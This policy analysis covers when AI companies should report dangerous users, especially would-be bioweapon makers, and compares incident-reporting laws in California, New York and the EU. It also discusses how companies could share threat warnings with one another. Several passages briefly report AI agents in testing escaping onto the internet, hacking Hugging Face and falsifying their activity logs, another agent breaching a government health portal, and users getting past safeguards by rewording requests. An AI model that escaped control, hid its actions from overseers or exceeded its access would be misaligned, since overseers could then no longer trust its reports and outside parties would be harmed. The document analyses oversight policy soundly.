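The legal question is whether OpenAI had any duty to warn. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it does not have a therapist's duty towards "a readily identifiable person". It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's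 prompts more than 1,800 times, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That figure may help OpenAI defend the model, but it makes the decision not to report harder to defend, because so many refusals are themselves a warning sign. Even if the families win, the duty might not cover biological plots, whose victims can seldom be identified in advance.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national minimum standard because, he said, AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". The federal government's Bill C-34 would require crisis protocols for cases involving violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), but much depends on details the government has yet to work out.

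Eby also said the shooting could have been prevented. A referral would have given the police more than seven months' warning, though nobody can know whether they would have found grounds to act. The right threshold is also easy to see in hindsight. Judging the new rule fairly would require knowing how many of the similar accounts OpenAI reviewed in June 2025 belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

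Anthropic also reports users, but Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that it has not published a threshold for doing so. In one case, its human reviewers passed on to law enforcement a conversation in which a Florida woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun. She now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) notes that this was at least the third such report since August.

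Anthropic seems to set a low bar for reporting threats against its own staff. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five of the threats appeared in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave police identifying information even when its security staff doubted that a threat was credible. An employer has good reason to be careful about its staff's safety, but a stricter test for reporting threats against other people would be hard to defend.

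Requiring violence to be imminent makes sense for shootings, because someone with a gun can act the same afternoon. But a person planning a biological attack has months of laboratory work ahead of him, and a developer is most likely to notice him before he has bought anything, when the attack is not imminent in any ordinary sense. If the developer waits until it is, the DNA makers and the police may already have had their own chances to notice him, and the developer will have lost the advantage of seeing him early. OpenAI's looser criteria solve only part of this problem, because they still require a potential risk of imminent violence. For biological weapons, it would be better to keep a strict test of credibility and give much less weight to timing.

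### Why most alarms are false

The case against simply reporting more people rests on arithmetic. Suppose a service has 900 million users, roughly as many as ChatGPT, which had 800 million a week in October 2025, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The other numbers in this example are invented. Nine users are planning a biological attack, and a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

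The classifier will probably catch all nine plotters. It will also flag 0.1% of 900 million users, which is 900,000 innocent people. Because plotters are so rare, a flagged user has only about a one in 100,000 chance of being one, even though the classifier is very accurate.

If the company hires reviewers to spend ten minutes on each flagged conversation, the work takes 150,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. If they clear 99% of the innocent users but also clear one plotter, the police receive the names of 9,000 innocent users and eight plotters.

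The company could also raise the classifier's threshold so that it flags only the most alarming conversations. Suppose this cuts the number of innocent people flagged a hundredfold, to 9,000, but the classifier now catches only six of the nine plotters. If the reviewers again clear 99% of the innocent people and wrongly clear one plotter, the police receive 95 names, five of which belong to plotters.

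| What the company does | Innocent people reported | Plotters reported | Plotters missed | Chance that a reported person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every flag to the police | 900,000 | 9 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Has people review the flags first | 9,000 | 8 | 1 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Raises the threshold and reviews | 90 | 5 | 4 | 1 in 19 |

A police force could investigate 95 people properly. The higher threshold spares 8,910 innocent people an investigation but misses three more plotters. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each plotter could do, so a sensible threshold may be lower for mass-casualty weapons than for threats to start a fist fight.

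The example understates how hard the reviewers' job would be. The innocent people a strict classifier flags are the ones who sound most like plotters, so reviewers would struggle to clear 99% of them. False alarms would also fall unevenly across the population, since a virologist might trigger a biology filter every week, while few bakers ever would.

None of this explains OpenAI's silence in the cases the Journal described. The arithmetic is a reason not to report people based on a flag alone, but OpenAI had already narrowed its users down to hundreds of people, and it later made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter. It could have had specialists review a few hundred biological cases and reported the worst.

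Companies also make mistakes after review. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 of them. A company can restore a wrongly banned user's account, but it can't take back a police report once officers have visited the user's home or employer.

### What the law allows

US law largely leaves the decision to the company. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store or process communications for the public from disclosing the contents. One exception allows a company to tell a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the act with email and rented computer storage in mind, so lawyers can argue about how far it covers a conversation with a chatbot. A careful company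 would assume that it does. The "imminent and credible" test is close to the emergency exception, and a company that reported a slow biological plot would have to argue that the danger was already urgent.

Consent is another exception, so privacy policies carry some weight. ConductAtlas compares two versions of Anthropic's policy. The older one already let the company disclose personal data to protect anyone's health and safety. The version in force since 8 July 2026 lets it share data with the police if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or to address illegal activity, and it does not mention imminence. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that the changes cover only consumer accounts; separate agreements govern business customers. It is far from certain that a court would treat acceptance of such a policy as consent to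 a police report.

The rules are stricter when the police request information than when a developer volunteers it. Anthropic requires a subpoena, a warrant or other valid legal process before it discloses anything, unless it believes that disclosure could prevent imminent physical harm or death. OpenAI received ten emergency requests from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

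The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is only likely to happen. "Suspicion" is a lower bar than "credible", and the act does not require the danger to be imminent. Lawmakers wrote the duty for services that store what their users upload, and it is less clear that it covers a private conversation with a chatbot. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also leaves room for a report. Its preamble recognises that a company has a legitimate interest in telling a competent authority about a possible crime or threat to public security, although the company may send only what that purpose requires.

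A different legal problem arises if a government asks a company to search its users' conversations. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution restricts searches by the government, but not a private company's searches of its own systems. If officials instigate a search, however, a court may decide that the company was acting as their agent. The search might then have needed a warrant, and without one the prosecution could lose the evidence. Suppose an agency gave a developer a list of pathogens and asked for the names of everyone who had enquired about them. If one of those people were later tried for plotting an attack, the defence would have a strong argument for excluding the conversations.

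Such problems have arisen in child-abuse cases. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the national clearing house for child-abuse reports was part of the government or its agent, and that it had searched a man's email by opening attachments the provider had not examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had looked at them.

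An AI developer can reduce the risk by deciding for its own reasons to search conversations, following its own published rules, and having an employee read each conversation before sending it to the authorities. Officials can still tell developers in general terms what threats worry them. A law that makes companies report what they happen to find is also safer than one that makes them search. Congress took this approach to child abuse. Companies must report apparent abuse material but do not have to search for it.

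### Banks, child protection and too many reports

Compulsory reporting has a long history in banking. US banks must tell the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau about suspicious transactions, generally those of $5,000 or more. The law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to warn the customer. Casinos, money-transfer firms and some other financial businesses have similar duties, and together with the banks they filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about roughly 4% of its reports. That is a low return on so much work, even allowing for the banks' interest in making the rules look wasteful and the chance that a report nobody follows up will help a detective who searches for the same name years later.

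The economist Előd Takáts modelled excessive reporting by banks in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". If a bank faces a heavy fine for missing a criminal but no penalty for a needless report, it will report almost everyone, and the authorities cannot tell which customers it really suspects. An AI company facing lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge has a similar incentive, and a badly written law would strengthen it.

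Child protection also generates many reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026, compared with the about 200 police referrals the company made in the following quarter. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to work out which of the clearing house's reports would lead them to a child in danger, partly because many companies sent too little information.

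Yet companies can identify child-abuse images more easily than biological threats, because the images are illegal in themselves and software can recognise known ones by their digital fingerprints. Asking a question about a virus is legal, and a vaccine researcher and a plotter may phrase it identically. A duty to report "suspicious biology" would therefore resemble bank reporting, including the reports that banks file mainly to avoid penalties. The legal protection banks receive for honest reports is worth copying, but companies should not be penalised for every missed case, at least until someone can define what they should have noticed.

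The authorities who receive these reports also need help. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), OpenAI announced support for child-safety investigators. Few police officers can read a virology transcript, so developers who send them one could reasonably be expected to explain it.

### Honest research and the cost of silence

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes wider reporting and instead wants companies to disclose how they handle such cases. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and a company that lowers its threshold for reporting will send more of these private remarks to the police. In biology, scientists are the most likely to be reported. A researcher who studies how a virus escapes immunity might reasonably worry about a visit from the police, or about a record that surfaces when she applies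 for a visa.

There is little direct evidence of how many researchers such worries deter. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of service of five AI developers and found rules vague enough to leave legitimate researchers unsure what they may do, though its examples come from security research and the social sciences. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism had fallen sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, even though readers had broken no law and faced no particular threat. A biologist might be at least as cautious if she knows that her chatbot's developer reports users to the authorities.

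Some of these people would switch to models they can run on their own computers, and so would the more careful plotters. A developer that reported too freely could end up seeing less of what either group does.

Failing to report a user can also do harm. In 2025 the Indian authorities arrested a doctor accused of plotting to attack crowded areas with a plant toxin, and officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history, according to Inc. An early warning about such a man would be valuable. But doctors have ordinary professional reasons to be interested in how poisons work, so his job would make a reviewer less suspicious. The case is a stronger argument for reading such accounts closely than for reporting every doctor who asks about toxins.

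The two sides disagree less about the clear cases than it may appear. Few people would object if OpenAI told the police about a user who said he wanted to poison strangers and then asked how. Most of the harm to research would come from reporting people who seem suspicious only because of the subject they ask about. A developer can avoid much of this harm by requiring some evidence about the person before it reports a user, such as that they said they wanted to hurt someone, tried to obtain materials under a false name, or returned under a new identity after being banned for seeking a weapon. Evading a regional block should count for much less, since honest scientists in blocked countries have to do that too.

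Developers could also meet Geist's demand for openness while reporting more biological cases. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including any particular measure, such as referral counts by country. It could publish the number of biological referrals and their outcomes without identifying anyone. Scientists could then see whether the police were receiving reports about a few apparent poisoners or about hundreds of fellow scientists.

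### Careless users

Some users are dangerous without meaning any harm. For example, a hobbyist who wants to find out what grows on raw chicken might ask a chatbot how to culture it in his kitchen. He is not a criminal. A biosafety officer, whose job is to prevent laboratory accidents, could help him more than a police officer could, by explaining why he should stop.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, expects AI to produce more "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who work with dangerous materials outside the usual safety rules and whose intent is benign or ambiguous. It proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology, which would build on existing schemes such as the US programme that regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

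Reporting careless users to biosafety bodies is sensible in principle, but it is harder than reporting them to the police. Many universities have a biosafety officer, but someone working at home usually has none. The law is also an obstacle. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosures to government bodies, so it would not let a developer send a student's conversation to a private university's safety office. The developer would need the student's consent or another exception.

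The simplest solution is for the chatbot to talk to the user first. It can explain the danger, decline to help with the risky step and suggest whom to ask, all without anyone disclosing a name. The developer can also send a registry an anonymous description of what went wrong, so that biosafety officers learn which mistakes are becoming common. If someone may already have been infected, the case is urgent and should go to a public-health agency, which can arrange treatment and trace contacts.

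Someone planning an attack could pretend to be a careless hobbyist, and a friendly warning would alert him that the company had noticed, so a developer should read the rest of the activity on his account before sending a warning. If the user hides what he is doing or carries on after a clear explanation, he is less likely to be merely careless, and a specialist should look at the case again.

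## Incident reports that the law requires

A developer in the United States can mostly choose whether to tell the police about a dangerous user, but a few recent laws require it to file an incident report, which notifies an authority that a harmful or dangerous event defined in the law has occurred. The European Union's rules have applied since August 2025, California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027.

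These laws cover very little of the activity that worries biodefence specialists. Nobody is known to have been harmed by the projects of the five scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed, or by the weapons advice that ChatGPT gave some users, so none of the three laws would have required a report on either.

### Who must report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, applies to developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term with four meanings:

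- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this results in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

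A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For a biological weapon, the model must also provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing it. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced a 2025 text whose wider definition of an incident included unauthorised use of a model if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final act sets a stricter deadline than California's. A developer must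 report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until its own investigation is finished.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, including any that directly or indirectly lead to a death or to serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment.

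A code of practice sets out how developers can meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still obey the act. The reporting deadline depends on the type of harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health.

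| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Main trigger for a biological attack | Harm from a catastrophic risk | The same | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
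| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, the same as in California | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
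| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | The same, including copies passed to other agencies | Officials must protect confidential information and trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement later |

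According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), EU enforcement for new models begins one year after the rules take effect, and enforcement for existing models begins after two years. The AI Office's powers over existing models therefore begin in August 2027.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in more than $1 million an hour, so California's maximum fine would be less than an hour's revenue, while the EU could fine it up to $300 million. Both states limit their fines to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer of a very large model must still report incidents but faces no fine under either act for failing to do so.

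All three laws leave out most biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make biological predictions or designs, because these tools are not general-purpose. A model that only designs proteins, for example, is not covered even if its designs could be dangerous.

### A blocked request, a dangerous answer and an attack

Three hypothetical events show how the definitions work. In the first, a user asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and the developer's classifier blocks the request. In the second, a user gets round the safeguards and receives a detailed and accurate answer, but the developer finds no sign that anyone has acted on it. In the third, someone makes and releases a pathogen with a model's help, and people fall seriously ill.

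The table also covers the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. The entries for this bill are less certain because they come from the summary in PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). According to PYMNTS, the bill covers incidents involving "potential" biological threats to public safety.

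| Event | California and New York | European Union | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | No report | No report | Unclear |
| Dangerous answer, no known harm | No report | No report | Probably a report |
| Attack that seriously injures 12 people | Doubtful | Report | Report |
| Attack that seriously injures 60 people | Report, if the model gave expert-level help | Report | Report |

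The two states and the EU treat a blocked request and a dangerous answer the same way, even though the safeguards failed only in the second case. An answer that could help someone make a weapon may well show that a catastrophic risk exists, but the state laws require the developer to report it only once it has led to harm.

It is unclear whether the smaller attack must be reported, because the state laws do not explain when a catastrophic risk "materializes". One could argue that it does so as soon as the weapon hurts anybody, or that 12 casualties are too few because the risk is defined by more than 50. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill modelled closely on California's law, avoids this doubt by including the figure of 50 in its definition of an incident. Until a court in California or New York settles the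 question, a sensible company would report an attack of any size.

Even if an incident caused 60 casualties, a company could argue that its model had only repeated published papers. The exemption for public information is reasonable in principle, but a company would have to decide within days whether its model had added anything to what a search engine offers, which researchers still disagree about.

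The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it does not cover a plot in progress. If a developer discovers that a user is a week away from releasing a pathogen, neither state's act requires the developer to call the police, because nobody has been harmed yet. Any report would be voluntary.

By the time 60 people are in hospital, public-health officials will know about the outbreak without help from an AI company. They may not know that the attacker used a model, what information he got from it, or whether he asked about a second target. A report could still help them a great deal, but it would come too late to prevent the first attack.

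The rule on stolen weights has a similar gap. A thief could remove a model's safeguards and run it where its developer couldn't monitor it, yet California and New York require developers to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. The Illinois bill, as introduced, would require them to report the theft itself, and the EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

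Developers do have to send governments other information about biological risk. In California and New York, large developers must regularly submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, notes that signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists biological attacks and accidents among the risks they must assess. These documents cover what a model might do, but not actual attempts to misuse it.

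### California's first test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

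Snow's conclusion is understandable because nobody was injured, but it was not obvious, since the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials could reasonably conclude that cheating on a cybersecurity test did not. If a hack by hundreds of runaway agents falls below the threshold, a single dangerous answer about a virus certainly does too.

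OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the hack, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, and developers do not have to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Nobody outside government can yet tell how many reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous totals every year from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A total of zero could mean that companies had no incidents, had only incidents below the threshold, or had failed to report.

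### A federal duty, and the future of the state laws

Moran's bill would require companies to notify the US Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering an incident, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. According to PYMNTS, the bill would cover biological threats, unauthorised access to model weights and models that try to evade human oversight, even if nobody is injured. Moran calls it an early-warning measure, which fits because it is the only one of the four sets of rules that might oblige a developer to report a dangerous answer before anyone acts on it.

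Congress has shown little sign of passing Moran's bill soon. In mid-September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) described such federal legislation as introduced and found no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. The existing federal rules concern other kinds of harm. For example, a company listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but this rule would do little to make companies report a dangerous conversation about virology. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Moran will have to introduce it again.

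In June two members of the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader proposal that would also create a duty to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Moran thinks a separate reporting bill has a better chance of passing, because Congress is still arguing about the rest of AI policy, including whether federal law should override state law.

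President Trump has already tried to limit the states' role with an executive order against state AI regulation, issued little more than a week before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but an act of Congress can override one, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

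Officials in both states can also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their state's own. A developer that follows the designated rule then meets the state's reporting requirement too, though New York would still require a copy of each report. The danger for biodefence is a federal law that overrides the state requirements without creating a reporting duty of its own.

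In October 2026, a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The demand came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The demand is not a statute, and the federal incident-handling practices that followed within days are voluntary, but a company that sells to the government has good reason to take the demand seriously.

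### How long a report can take

Reports can be late even when the deadline is short. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

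Each of these deadlines starts when the developer discovers or becomes aware of something, so a company that does not look closely can take months to report an incident without breaking the law. New York's "reasonable belief" test stops a company from putting off its conclusion, but it does not make the company look for incidents. The EU code does more, requiring signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

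Time matters more in an outbreak than in most computer breaches. If ten people have caught an engineered disease and cases double every three days, there will be 20 cases after 72 hours and 320 after 15 days. The 24-hour rule would probably apply to such an attack in California and New York, if it counted as a critical safety incident. The EU code would allow ten days after a death, or 15 if the victims were seriously ill but alive. A responsible developer would phone the health authorities long before that and complete the form later.

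The developer may also be slow to learn that its model was involved. It might find out only when the police name a suspect and its staff search for his account. If he used a service with zero data retention, they may find no conversations to examine.

### What a biological report should contain

Incident reports in California and New York need only cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An official could learn from this that something has gone wrong, but a biologist would need more detail to judge how dangerous it is. EU reports must also cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's corrective action and an analysis of the root cause. Signatories must update their reports every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send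 a final report within 60 days.

Like a good police referral, a useful biological report would also include how far the user seems to have got and what the company does not know. It should identify which model the user used, which safeguards were on, whether the model answered, and whether a qualified biologist has checked the answer. That check matters because an alarming answer may be less urgent than a mundane one if the alarming answer is wrong and the mundane one works. The developer should also name someone investigators can call at night.

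In a first report on the dangerous answer in the example above, the company might say that over nine days one user got around the filter on a named model and obtained accurate help with one stage of producing a pathogen. It might add that a virologist has reviewed the answer, that the user claims to have laboratory training but the company has not confirmed this, and that it has closed the account and is looking for others. An official could act on this report without seeing the answer itself.

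Only specialists should receive the model's answer, as in a police referral. The same applies to the wording that defeated the safeguards and to the name of the biological agent, if that name would reveal what the user was trying to do. The user's name should go only to investigators, and only if the evidence justifies an investigation. A general incident office has little use for any of these details, and collecting them there would let thieves steal them all from one place.

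Leaving the conversation out of the report also makes it easier to comply with the Stored Communications Act. A plain description of how a safeguard failed doesn't have to identify anyone.

The exemptions from public-records laws are sensible, but they only stop the public from obtaining reports through records requests. California can still share reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, although its officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to public safety. New York's office may consider such risks but does not have to. Both states should forward biological reports quickly, because the emergency office and the financial regulator that receive them probably employ few virologists.

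Confidentiality may also encourage companies to be frank. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, although the law firm doubts whether this will always hold in practice. The Commission also wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because early signs are scattered and easily lost. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that signatories of the code must keep incident records for at least five years.

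### How much the law should cover

A narrow definition has advantages. If every blocked question about a pathogen required a report, officials would have the same trouble with false alarms as those who sort through millions of bank reports. After the Hugging Face hack, a spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every security breach.

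The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps AI developers share safety information, also favours precision. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation to a government workshop, it warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis and against rules under which sharing information could accidentally trigger a reporting duty. If telling a competitor about a weakness obliged a company to file a legal report, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to say less. The second worry is reasonable, even though the forum's members have an obvious interest in lighter duties.

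A broad duty to report could even discourage companies from looking for problems, since they find most of the dangerous answers by searching for them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for handling conflicts of interest.

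Matias and Zhang nevertheless want to extend the reporting requirement to companies that adapt and supply freely downloadable models, whose use the original developers cannot see. They also think that training compute is a poor guide to danger, and that the law should consider what a model can do on its own and where people use it. For biology, considering these factors would help most with capable models that fall below the 10²⁶ threshold.

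GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses, which the European Commission's code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A hospital that recorded only fatal drug errors would learn nothing from a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time. Near-miss reports matter even more in biology, because successful attacks are so rare that a system limited to harmful events may record nothing for years, and the first event recorded could be a catastrophe. GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, and to require independent investigations of the most serious events.

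The law should probably require an individual report for each dangerous answer but only totals for blocked requests. Companies could report the totals every few months, which would show officials whether attempts were rising without sending them anyone's name. An answer should count as dangerous if it gave someone expert-level help with a biological weapon, beyond what they could find elsewhere, even if nobody is known to have used the answer. California and New York already have most of the wording for this in their definition of catastrophic risk. They would only need to remove the requirement that harm has occurred. New York's "reasonable belief" test would also make it harder for a company to avoid reporting by never asking a biologist to check the answer.

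OpenAI has asked California to widen its law in a different way. Its August 2026 proposal concerns conduct that could break through another company's security and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack but not a dangerous answer about a pathogen. California's annual review of SB 53 will not add such answers either, because it considers which models and developers the law should cover, not which events they should report. New York may be able to move faster, since its new office can consider additional reporting requirements through regulation.

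## Sharing threat information among AI companies

None of the reporting laws requires a developer to warn its competitors, although a banned user may well go to one of them next, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, also switched models when Fable's safeguards hindered its attempt to copy the hacking abilities of American models. Its employees moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, and Anthropic reports that they did so expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

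Banning a user delays them somewhat, but the company that banned them can no longer see what they do. If they move to another company's model, that company doesn't know their history and may need weeks to notice what the first company had already found.

Some users split their work among several companies' models from the start. In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to play more than 4,700 fictitious people on dating apps. Another model suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to take part, and an image model made the profile pictures. No single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic told the other AI companies how the studio was using their models, which none of them could easily have worked out alone. Someone could split a biological project among companies in the same way.

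### What a warning has to contain

Suppose that a company called Alder bans a user and wants to warn a competitor called Birch. (The companies and all the figures in this example are fictional.) If Alder writes only that someone is seeking help with a dangerous virus, Birch can do nothing, because thousands of students and scientists ask it about viruses every day. A more useful warning might read:

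> Over 12 days in May, one user tried about 40 times to get help with making an animal virus spread more easily. Our filter blocked 37 of the attempts. A virologist on our staff has read our answers to the other three and thinks they helped him little. After each refusal, he tried again and gave a different purpose. He seems to have access to a laboratory, but we have not confirmed this, and we do not know his name or his aims. He used a disposable email address and two rented servers, whose addresses we attach. We closed his account on 24 May. We ask that you tell us whether you find a match and delete the server addresses after 60 days.

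Birch searches its records and finds that 4,000 accounts have used the same two servers, because a popular reseller rents them. Of these, 150 contain questions about virology from the past month, and only two show the same run of refusals and changing explanations. A reviewer can read both in an afternoon. She might find that one belongs to a student writing an essay and that the other contains some of the questions Alder described. Birch can then apply its own rules to the second account and tell Alder what it found.

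Birch can use the dates to decide where to look. It needs the deletion date because rented servers change hands, and the next customer to use one may be innocent. Because Alder says what it doesn't know, Birch should be less likely to treat the warning as proof.

A mistaken warning could cut an honest scientist off from every leading model at once, so Birch should review the account before it acts. If Alder reverses its ban, it should send a correction.

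### What competitors can safely share

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed signals that companies could share to stop others from copying their models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the list: "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to learn whether they received the same request, without showing each other the text.

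Hashes are more useful for detecting attempts to copy a model than for detecting biological misuse. When Alibaba was copying Claude, it included the same instruction in every request, so another company could have searched for that instruction's hash. But changing one letter of a text normally produces a completely different hash, and a scientist who types his own questions will rarely send two companies exactly the same words. Warnings about biological misuse therefore have to rely more on describing how the user behaved.

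| Information | How it helps the recipient | Main problem | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of behaviour | Shows what to search for | Some honest researchers behave the same way | Share widely |
| General description of the concern | Shows which specialist should look | Few problems if it stays general | Share widely |
| Server addresses, payment details and other account signals | Help to find the same user | Privacy, and innocent people may share a server | Share after human review, with a deletion date |
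| Wording that got past a safeguard | Lets the recipient test and repair its own | Works on any model that nobody has repaired, and shows competitors a weakness | Share with named safety staff |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Warn of abilities that other models may soon have | Trade secrets | Share a summary |
| The conversation or a dangerous answer | Seldom needed to find the user | Privacy and information hazard | Withhold from competitors |

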